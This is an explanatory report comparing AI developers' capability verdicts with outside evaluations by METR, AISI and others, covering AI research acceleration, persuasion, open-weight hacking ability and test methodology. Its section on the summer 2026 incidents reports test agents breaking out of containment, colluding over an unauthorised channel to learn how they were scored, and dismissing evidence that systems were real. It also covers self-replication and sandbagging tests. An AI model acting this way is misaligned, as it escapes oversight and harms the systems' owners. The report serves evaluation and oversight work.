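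*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks hardly get harder for AI models as the time people need to complete them rises from two minutes to 30. A model's time horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. The best models passed through much of the easier range in 2024 and early 2025, from about 6 minutes for GPT-4o to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This may explain some of the fast growth in time horizons since 2024.

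### What a time horizon leaves out

METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear instructions, and mostly involve software. The people it times come to each task with little background, like a new employee or a freelancer. A model with an eight-hour horizon therefore may not be able to do what someone who has known a project for years can do in a day. METR has also found that models do worse on messier tasks, and that they score much lower when people judge the whole result than when a program checks whether it passes.

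METR tried to cover more of this in its November update by asking models to design new evaluations. Its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. This kind of judgement matters in AI research because someone has to choose which of many possible experiments get computing power. Epoch AI also gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none of the models met the standard it expects of an employee, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

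Directly measuring how AI affects people's work has also become harder. In a randomised trial by METR, AI models from early 2025 slowed experienced developers down. Newer models seemed to speed developers up in a follow-up, but METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called the method unreliable. Some developers refused to take part or withheld the tasks they expected AI to help with most, so the true gain was probably larger than the data suggested. Others ran several AI agents at once, which made the time spent on any one task less informative.

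METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a possible replacement that doesn't require anyone to work without AI. Participants were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and had eight hours of their own working time to speed up a program that trains a model further. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot involved only one task, which had a measurable goal. Because it compared two AI models, it also cannot show how much faster researchers work with AI than without it.

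### AISI's tests of autonomy

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also found rapid improvement on its own tasks. On software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, the best models succeeded less than 5% of the time in late 2023 and more than 40% of the time by mid-2025. That fits METR's time horizons of two to four hours for the best models of that period, although AISI relied on experts' guesses of how long its tasks take.

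AISI also tested simplified versions of the steps a model would need to copy itself onto other computers without permission. Success rates rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Models could sometimes deliberately underperform on a test when AISI told them to, but AISI had seen no evidence of a model trying to underperform or copy itself unprompted. No company's threshold for AI research refers to self-replication, so these results can't be compared with the companies' verdicts on those thresholds. The results cover only models released by October 2025.

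### Anthropic's verdicts up to November 2026

Anthropic had two thresholds for AI research in 2025. The lower one concerned the work of an entry-level researcher, and in May the company judged that Claude Opus 4 was below it. In February 2026 it still judged its best model to be below the threshold then in force, but with less confidence.

By August, the question was whether Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assessed its models as of 15 July, put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) highlighted one of those models because the public had no access to it. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), a private version of the report was less definite, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate more likely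 to be too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true overall factor exceeded two.

The next verdicts appeared in the prospectus for Anthropic's public share sale. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares its successive versions. On 2 November, Anthropic wrote in the prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it placed that model below the threshold but called the assessment uncertain. The next day, it wrote in the prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

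The two November verdicts are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic count a doubling that it expects as well as one it has observed. Counting expected doublings is useful in practice because benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research behind them is finished, so a company that waited for the scores would always act late. Anthropic acknowledged in the prospectus that it had in the past failed to notice an acceleration until afterwards. But outsiders cannot check the decision without the forecasts, which Anthropic has not published. It also did not say which future models it meant, or how much acceleration it expected from them.

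### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR examined Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. It used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave METR data on unreleased models, training computation and the use of AI inside the company. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

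The main published measurement was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had gained points 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported that METR had confidently ruled out growth in training computation as the cause.

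These figures cannot establish whether Anthropic had passed a threshold of exactly two. When METR included other developers' models in the calculation, the factor fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. The factor also depends on the baseline, which Anthropic's policy defines as the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much. METR's baseline was the average rate between March 2024 and October 2025. That could be too high, because AI may already have helped a little during that period, but it could also be too low, because the average may be below the fastest sustained rate.

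The shape of the trend is also open to dispute. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that the data also fit a single jump with the first Mythos model, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. On that reading, Anthropic had clearly sped up but not doubled its pace.

METR had stronger evidence than the index, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic did so to avoid helping other developers speed up. The redactions covered forecasts for future models, which Anthropic relied on five days later. In October, Anthropic had removed nothing from METR's shorter *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). That review covered a different part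 of the August report and drew only on the company's internal report, without the wider data.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also assessed the August verdict. It agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. The phrase "less than a factor of 2" was accurate for that indicator, but would give most readers the impression of a comfortable margin. METR thought that the public version understated the acceleration. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold in July.

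### How much faster the researchers would have to be

On 6 November, Cotra went further than her employer, writing in a personal capacity that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). She had not worked on METR's assessment or seen the redacted evidence.

Cotra also worked out what a doubling would mean for Anthropic's researchers. Model capability grows through more training computation and better methods. If AI speeds up only the methods, they have to improve more than twice as fast for total progress to double. For example, if computation and methods each contribute one unit of progress a year, doubling the total means four units, and methods must supply three of them if computation still supplies one. Cotra put the required factor at about two to three, allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up and how much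 of it came from AI.

Better methods require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power grows no faster, researchers' effective work has to grow by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra raised this estimate to about ten times, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff had informally reported a similar gain of about twelve times.

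The agreement with the staff's figure offers limited reassurance, because people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up and Cotra's result is sensitive to her assumption that work and experiments matter equally. If researchers' work counted for two-thirds, a threefold improvement in methods would need about a fivefold gain in work (3 to the power 1.5), before any allowance for harder ideas. Her calculation does explain how METR could find modest gains on a single research task, or models with poor judgement, even if AI greatly sped up work elsewhere in the company. But it assumes that progress has doubled, so it isn't independent evidence of the doubling.

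### Whether METR was ahead of Anthropic

The order of publication was as follows:

| Date in 2026 | Who | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic | Progress has accelerated by less than a factor of two |
| 2 November | Anthropic | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR | The July models had plausibly crossed it |
| 6 November | Cotra, personally | Anthropic seems to have crossed it |
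| 9 November | Anthropic | Mythos 5.2 has not met it, though this is uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic | It has met the threshold, judging by expected progress |

METR published its judgement five days before Anthropic, but the two are better treated as simultaneous. METR used Anthropic's data, and Anthropic could redact METR's text before publication, so Anthropic presumably knew the conclusions when it revised its prospectus. The judgements also covered different models, since METR looked back at models from July while Anthropic relied on models it had not yet built.

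METR's more important contribution was to reopen the August verdict. Without its review, the public would have had no reason to suspect that Anthropic's private estimate was so close to two. If the July models had crossed the threshold, the company declared it almost four months late.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times about six weeks before METR's report. Outsiders who relied on public evidence knew less than the company until it gave some of them inside access.

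### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In its February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI rated the model below High for AI self-improvement. That same day, the company treated a model as High in hacking for the first time. In Google DeepMind's spring 2025 tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the company's warning level only for hacking, not for AI research. No outside body has examined either company's internal progress the way METR examined Anthropic's.

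OpenAI and Google have published some data on how well AI does their own research work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared these figures with horizons that other analysts had projected from benchmark scores. At 80% reliability, the projections were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured on its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is a strong objection to reading a projected horizon as a forecast of what AI can do in a real laboratory, but a weaker one to METR, which did not make those projections and warns that its tasks are tidier than real work.

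The three companies would also describe the same acceleration differently. If AI doubled OpenAI's rate of progress, the company would still be far from the indicator it gives for its Critical level, which is a generation's improvement in a fifth of the time. It would probably have passed its High level, which requires only that AI help each researcher as much as a capable engineer would. The same doubling would arguably also meet Google DeepMind's lower level, which is progress substantially faster than the historical rate. A company's silence or milder rating is therefore no evidence that its research is moving more slowly than Anthropic's.

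### The break-ins of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. On 19 July, a few agents also used other agents' work to get into OpenAI's research computers.

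Anthropic disclosed four cases between July and September in which Claude models entered real systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had dismissed evidence that the systems were real. British government testers also reported an incident of their own.

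Hacking skill was the least surprising part of the incidents, because both companies' models were already known to be capable hackers and the agents were taking tests designed to measure that skill. The incidents mostly exposed failures of conduct and containment. The models pursued a score or a task beyond its proper limits, and the barriers around them did not hold.

But the Hugging Face case did involve one ability that the usual tests miss, the ability of many agents to organise themselves around a goal nobody gave them. METR calculates a time horizon from separate attempts, each in its own environment, so the measure does not capture what hundreds of agents can achieve by sharing their discoveries. AISI's published self-replication tests measure whether a model can complete certain steps, not whether a group of agents will organise itself in this way. AISI's earlier finding that models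 had not, unprompted, tried to copy themselves or underperform was accurate for the behaviours it covered, but it gave little warning of this kind of coordination.

### Models that outsiders have not tested

On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

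The report relies on what employees told a news outlet and contains no test results, so it cannot show that any particular model has crossed a threshold. But it is consistent with what METR found when it had access. Mowshowitz noted that, based only on Anthropic's public models, one could argue that progress had jumped once with Mythos and had not accelerated lastingly. The scores of the unreleased models made that argument much harder to defend.

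METR publishes a time horizon only once a model is public, which leaves a gap in any comparison of dates. A model that a company uses for its own research and never releases may speed up AI progress more than any other model, yet never appear on METR's chart.

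## Persuasion and open-weight models: cases with little or no company verdict to compare

OpenAI used to rate its models for persuasion as well as for biology, hacking and autonomy. It stopped rating persuasion in April 2025, so it had no current verdict to compare with the very large study of AI persuasion that AISI published later that year. Comparison is also difficult for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run, because much of the evidence on how well they can hack comes from government institutes.

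### OpenAI's persuasion ratings

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defined four levels of persuasion, based on how much human persuasive effort a model could replace at almost no cost. A Low model was about as persuasive as a low-quality article. A Medium model matched typical human efforts, such as an opinion piece from a reputable news source or a conversation with a randomly chosen person. A High model was as persuasive as someone who changes opinion across a country, and a Critical model could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI could release a High model only after safeguards lowered its rating to Medium.

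In 2024 OpenAI rated GPT-4o Medium for persuasion. The *GPT-4o System Card* describes separate studies of text and voice. The model's articles and chatbots were no more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers, though they were more persuasive in three of twelve cases. This put text just inside Medium under thresholds that OpenAI had registered in advance. Persuasion was the only category in which GPT-4o scored above Low, so it also determined the model's overall rating.

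OpenAI kept its persuasion risk rating for voice at Low. It surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states without a close Senate race and measured changes in their hypothetical party preferences. Talking to the model shifted opinions 65% as much as talking to a person, and an AI audio clip had 78% of the effect of a human one. A week later, both AI effects were within one percentage point of zero.

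When OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI gave a narrower reason, that persuasion did not fit the framework's criteria. It had limited the framework to severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also thought many of the problems needed solutions across society. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) lists the measures that would remain: rules for how OpenAI's models behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as influence operations.

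The definition of severe harm cannot fully explain the change, because OpenAI used almost the same definition in 2023, when it included persuasion. The new framework also required a risk to be plausible, measurable and impossible to create with the tools of 2021, and its harm to be immediate or irreversible. OpenAI did not say which of these conditions persuasion failed to meet. A slow change in public opinion is arguably neither immediate nor irreversible, and it is hard to see how it would cause thousands of deaths. But in 2023 OpenAI had called Critical persuasion "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states", and a model that fitted that description could surely do damage on the required scale. The decision makes more sense if OpenAI thought models were unlikely to become that persuasive than if it thought such persuasion would be harmless.

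OpenAI used to count tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving away access or information) as part of its persuasion category. It still studies deception of a model's overseers and social engineering during long autonomous attacks, but as research topics with no High or Critical level. Political persuasion is not one of those topics either.

### Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation

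Five months later, on 22 September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) did the opposite and added a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if someone could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts", according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). The lower tier that Google DeepMind introduced in April 2026 does not cover manipulation.

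The company published its research on the subject in March 2026. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers randomly assigned people to a comparison group without AI, a model explicitly instructed to manipulate them, or a model that steered them without such instructions. They measured choices as well as opinions, for example in simulated investments or preferences between dietary supplements. The models were least effective on health, and success on one subject did not predict success on another. A company that tests only political opinions could therefore miss a model that is good at manipulating investors.

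Google also tested Gemini 3 Pro for manipulation, one of the four risks covered in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). King calls the threshold "exploratory" and does not say how close the model came to it.

### AISI's experiments

By then, AISI had measured political persuasion on a larger scale with researchers from Oxford, the London School of Economics, Stanford and MIT. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) first reported the results in July 2025, three months after OpenAI dropped the category. The journal *Science* published them on 4 December (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2025, *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*).

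The three experiments involved 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The models ranged from very small open ones to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were among the most advanced in May 2025. Each participant rated their agreement with statements about an issue from 0 to 100, chatted with a model that had been told to persuade them, and rated the statements again. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

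The most persuasive standard model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved people by 11.8 points on average in conversation. GPT-4.5 moved them by 10.5 and Grok 3 by 9.1. Conversation was much more persuasive than a 200-word message written by GPT-4.5, which moved people by only 6.9 points. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed 36–42% of the original effect.

Hackenburg and colleagues then compared the things that might make a model more persuasive:

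| Change | Average gain in points |
|---|---|
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Having a second model choose the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Training a model with ten times as much computation | 1.6 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

The small effect of personal information is evidence against the common fear that AI will persuade people mainly by tailoring messages to each of them. Storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values were also less persuasive than facts. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions.

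Overall, 81% of those claims were accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive generally made them less accurate. When researchers told the March version of GPT-4o to use facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The errors were probably a by-product of making models more persuasive, because in one test a model told to invent information made more false claims but was no more persuasive. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model making many claims may run out of reliable facts and turn to weaker material.

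Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and other methods had an average effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of the claims in conversations using that combination were inaccurate.

### What the persuasion results imply about severe harm

A 26-point effect is large for a nine-minute conversation, but it may not convert anyone. Someone who moves from 20 to 46 out of 100 still disagrees, but less strongly. If the strongest effects faded as GPT-4o's did, an average shift of 15.9 points would shrink to about six after a month. The participants were also paid. AISI considers it unclear how many people would choose to have long, fact-filled political conversations with an AI, and in December 2025 it saw little evidence of anyone using such systems for malicious persuasion at scale.

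The experiments also didn't measure what people did afterwards. OpenAI's voice study came a little closer by asking about party preferences, and found that the effect had almost disappeared after a week. The two studies are too different to compare directly, but attachment to a party may well be harder to shift than a view on a single policy.

These results show that persuasion can be measured, which rules out one possible defence of OpenAI's decision to remove it from a framework about mass death and enormous economic damage. Testers can measure persuasion more directly than they can measure help with biological weapons, because they can ethically have models try to persuade thousands of volunteers. But they have no way to infer severe harm from shifts on an opinion scale, so the results do not show that OpenAI's decision was wrong.

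AISI's findings also don't show where GPT-4o falls on OpenAI's old scale, because that scale compared models with people and Hackenburg and colleagues included no human persuaders. The findings are a poor match for Google DeepMind's threshold too. King separates harmful manipulation, which exploits emotional and cognitive weaknesses, from persuasion with facts and evidence, which she regards as beneficial. AISI's most persuasive models relied on facts, or on claims that looked like facts. A model that changes minds by making 22 claims in a conversation, about seven of them false, doesn't fit clearly into either category.

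The two versions of GPT-4o were thought to be equal in size and differed mainly in their later training, yet the newer one was more persuasive by more than the 3.2 points Hackenburg and colleagues would expect from a hundredfold increase in computation. Before fully reassessing an updated model, Google DeepMind checks whether its abilities have grown materially, using signs such as its size and its scores on general benchmarks. An update that mainly improved persuasion could pass that check unnoticed unless the company also ran its manipulation tests.

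Small models can also be persuasive. A version of Llama with 8 billion parameters, small enough for a laptop, rose from about 6 points to about 9 when a second model chose its replies, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues concluded that people with limited computing power could build highly persuasive systems outside the control of any large developer. Their experiment does not quite demonstrate this, because the second model was a version of GPT-4o, trained on more than 56,000 conversations. Someone who wanted to avoid OpenAI's safeguards would have to replace it with an open model. Still, the finding suggests that a threshold applied only to the most capable models would miss much of the risk.

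### Developers with no published biology tests

In June 2025, Ho and Berg found no information on biology tests for four developers. Three of them (Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) are known for models with downloadable weights, and the fourth was xAI. The count is now eighteen months old, and the companies may have run tests that they did not make public.

When a developer has published no verdict, readers have to rely on outside tests alone, and the evaluators' judgments cannot be compared with the developer's. These tests have covered hacking better than biology. For example, CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025, on hacking, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics. Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at the time but lagged behind the leading American ones.

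SaferAI, a safety non-profit, included biology in its tests of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the model was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, and it refused none of the offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks.

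### The joint test of Kimi K3

An outside warning about an open-weight model is most useful before the developer publishes the weights, because the developer cannot withdraw copies people have already downloaded or add filters to them.

The British and American institutes published their results in time for Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K3. Moonshot made it available on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, and the institutes updated it on 12 August. They compared the model with other models, rather than with any company's threshold:

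| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | – |
| ExploitBench flaws used to run the attacker's own code | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through "The Last Ones" (32 steps) | Step 17 | Step 11 | Step 28.5 |

The ExploitBench score counts partial progress, such as crashing the browser component or reading memory that should be out of reach, so Kimi K3 could score 32% without completing any attack of the most serious kind. It did clearly better than the best earlier open-weight model but fell well short of the best closed ones.

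However, Kimi K3 took over the whole simulated network in one of its ten attempts, as Claude Mythos Preview had first done in AISI's April results. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%, so the result shows that Kimi K3 can do this but gives little idea of how often it would succeed for an attacker, even on a network without defenders.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes tested the American models with some safeguards switched off to see the models' full ability, but the public versions have those safeguards on. The results therefore understate the difference between what an ordinary user could do with Kimi K3 and with an American model of the same skill. The institutes called their assessment preliminary, partly because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run.

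Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. A licence can restrict how law-abiding companies use a model, but it will not deter criminals.

### How AISI measures the gap

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had estimated shortly before how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking. AISI runs an open-weight model on its tests, finds the leading closed model that got similar results, and counts the months between their release dates.

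It used 70 of its short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and ten runs of "The Last Ones":

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | "The Last Ones" | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | "The Last Ones" | None (worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5) | More than 7 months |

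AISI estimated from these results that the gap was four to seven months. Its unpublished tests of models released between January and September 2025 had shown a gap of six to ten months. The gap has probably narrowed, but the evidence is weak because the new range comes from only two models, overlaps with the old one, and excludes DeepSeek V4-Pro's result on the simulated network. In December 2025 AISI had also quoted a gap of four to eight months, but that figure came from other organisations' data on general AI performance, so it can't be used to check the trend in hacking.

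AISI made little effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. However, the method measures how long ago closed models had the ability that open models have now. This matches the time open models will take to reach today's best closed models only while progress is steady.

Suppose closed models improve by one unit a month and open models follow five units behind, so the measured gap is five months. Then suppose a new closed model jumps ten units at once, while open models keep their old pace. For the next five months, testers would still measure a five-month gap, because open models would still be matching closed models from before the jump. After that the gap would grow, reaching fifteen months when an open model matched the one that made the jump.

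AISI was in this position when it made its estimate. GLM-5.2 matched models from February 2026 or earlier, and the large jump in hacking ability came in April with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI warned that its figure does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat that jump.

Kimi K3 was the next test of how far open models lag, and the answer depends on which result is compared. It averaged 17 steps on "The Last Ones", close to the 16 that AISI had reported for Opus 4.6, a model about five months older. It achieved one complete takeover, about three months after AISI reported the first by any model. But it had not come close to Mythos Preview's result on ExploitBench, so in July nobody could yet say how many months open models would need to match that result.

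### When a flagged ability becomes freely available

GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for hacking. By June, anyone could download GLM-5.2, which did about as well on AISI's short tasks. This does not mean that GLM-5.2 had reached High, because OpenAI also required success on longer attacks, and on AISI's simulated network GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model from November 2025. Still, part of the ability that had led OpenAI to add safeguards was available without them after four months.

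If open-weight models trail by four to seven months, one would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. The gap roughly measures how much time Anthropic's restrictions on the model gave defenders. This is little time for organisations that take months to install updates.

Weaker open models could be more useful to attackers than their scores indicate, because they cost less to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on AISI's network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Anthropic's. Extra attempts help only if the model sometimes succeeds, and on a defended network each failure might raise an alarm.

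None of these figures can be applied to biology, as AISI pointed out about its own estimate. Anthropic flagged Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. If biology had followed the general gap of four to eight months, a comparable open-weight model would have appeared between September 2025 and January 2026. Confirming that would require biology tests of the open-weight models from those months.

The missing verdicts could also affect companies that do publish theirs. OpenAI's rules allow it to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must first confirm this rigorously, judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind also considers what other public models can do, reasoning that another capable model adds little risk if a similar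 one is already available with few safeguards. Both rules require knowing what the other model can do. If its developer has published no tests, that evidence has to come from bodies such as AISI and CAISI, or from a competitor that would save money and effort on safeguards by finding the model dangerous.

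## Why the same model can receive different verdicts: access, test method and disclosure

Rules that let one company relax its safeguards because of another company's model depend on people agreeing about what that model can do. People often disagree, even when they run the same test. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, collected examples in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (2025), a review of what OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published about their tests. He concluded that the companies were underestimating their models, and complained that they seldom explained why their results, many of which looked strong, meant a model was safe.

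### A score that rose from 5% to 100%

One of his examples came from Meta. In 2024 the company tested several language models on CyberSecEval 2, its own set of hacking tasks, and concluded that such models were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 5% on the tasks that involved a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets an attacker write more data into a program's memory than the program has set aside for it.

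Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, reran the tasks. Meta had shown the model a program and asked for an answer without letting it reason first. Glazunov and Brand let it reason, read the code, run its own scripts and watch the program in a debugger. Their software then automatically checked whether each answer worked.

| Set-up for GPT-4 Turbo | One try | Best of 10 tries | Best of 20 tries |
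|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompt, as rerun by Project Zero | 2% | 12% | 20% |
| Tools and room to reason | 71% | 100% | 100% |

Most of the improvement came from the tools and the reasoning, since one try with them beat 20 tries without them. The wording of the prompt also mattered, as Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller Google model, reached 26% with the tools and 20 tries, but up to 72% once the prompt told it to find and exploit a vulnerability.

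Stein-Perlman is not quite right to present the case as Meta misjudging its own models, because Glazunov and Brand did not retest any Meta model. But Meta had drawn a conclusion about language models in general that its test could not support. That conclusion may still have been correct. Glazunov and Brand thought that models needed substantial progress before they would matter to security researchers' daily work, because every task contained a flaw to find, while real research mostly consists of working out where to look. In an earlier post, *New website analyzing AI companies’ model evals*, Stein-Perlman reports that Meta later called the missing tools and reasoning a "limitation" but used the same method in its next round of tests.

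In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) used the same case to argue that tests can establish only a lower bound on a model's ability. Readers can judge how strongly a failed test suggests that a model lacks an ability only if they know what the testers tried.

### One try or several

Testers also have to decide how many tries a model gets. If a model succeeds on a task with probability p each time, and the tries are independent, it fails all n of them with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n:

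| Chance of success per try | 5 tries | 10 tries | 50 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 39% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 99% |
| 30% | 83% | 97% | Almost 100% |

A model that succeeds one time in ten can thus look weak in one report and capable in another. Applying the formula to an average over many tasks gives too high a figure. If a model has a 20% chance on half the tasks and none on the rest, its average is also 10%, but it will solve only about 45% of the tasks when given ten tries at each.

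Stein-Perlman argued for counting several tries, because people who use a model can usually try again or pick the best of its answers. Anthropic had once planned to count some programming tasks as passed if the model succeeded once in ten tries, on the grounds that a model with a 10% success rate can probably be improved easily. It later reported single tries. The case for several tries is good in hacking and programming, where the user can run the code and see whether it works. It is weaker in biology, where a beginner with ten protocols, one of them correct, might need months in a laboratory to find the correct one.

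Google DeepMind's score for Gemini 2.5 Pro on AI research tasks depended heavily on how it was calculated. The tasks came from RE-Bench, where a score of 1 means matching a good human-written solution. According to Stein-Perlman, the company first reported about 0.15 and then, after allowing for several attempts, about 0.72. Google gives the corrected figure as 0.73 and explains only that it recalculated the score "using METR’s methodology". The company did not change its verdict that the model was below both of its thresholds for AI research.

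The verdict may well have been right, since Google also wrote that the model achieved roughly 10–30% of human experts' performance on average, and experts can do much better than the reference solution. But Google had not said what score would change the verdict, so a reader who saw the score rise almost fivefold could not tell how close the model had come to that threshold.

Anthropic and METR also got different results on part of RE-Bench. Anthropic scored the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 0.21 and its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 0.24. METR had earlier scored the older model at 0.51. The two testers' scores for that model differed by 0.30, ten times the difference between the two models in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic said its scores were not directly comparable with METR's because of differences in infrastructure, which it hoped to reduce.

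Stein-Perlman suspected that Anthropic had got less performance out of the model, though he admitted he had not investigated how METR calculated its scores. Gemini's score rose a lot when Google corrected it to use METR's method of calculation, so some of Anthropic's gap may also come from a difference in calculation.

### How long the model may work

Newer models can work on a task for hours, so the computing budget has become as important as the number of tries. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported the effect of raising the institute's limit on each hacking task from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million. The length of task that the best models could complete 80% of the time rose from roughly two hours to 14.

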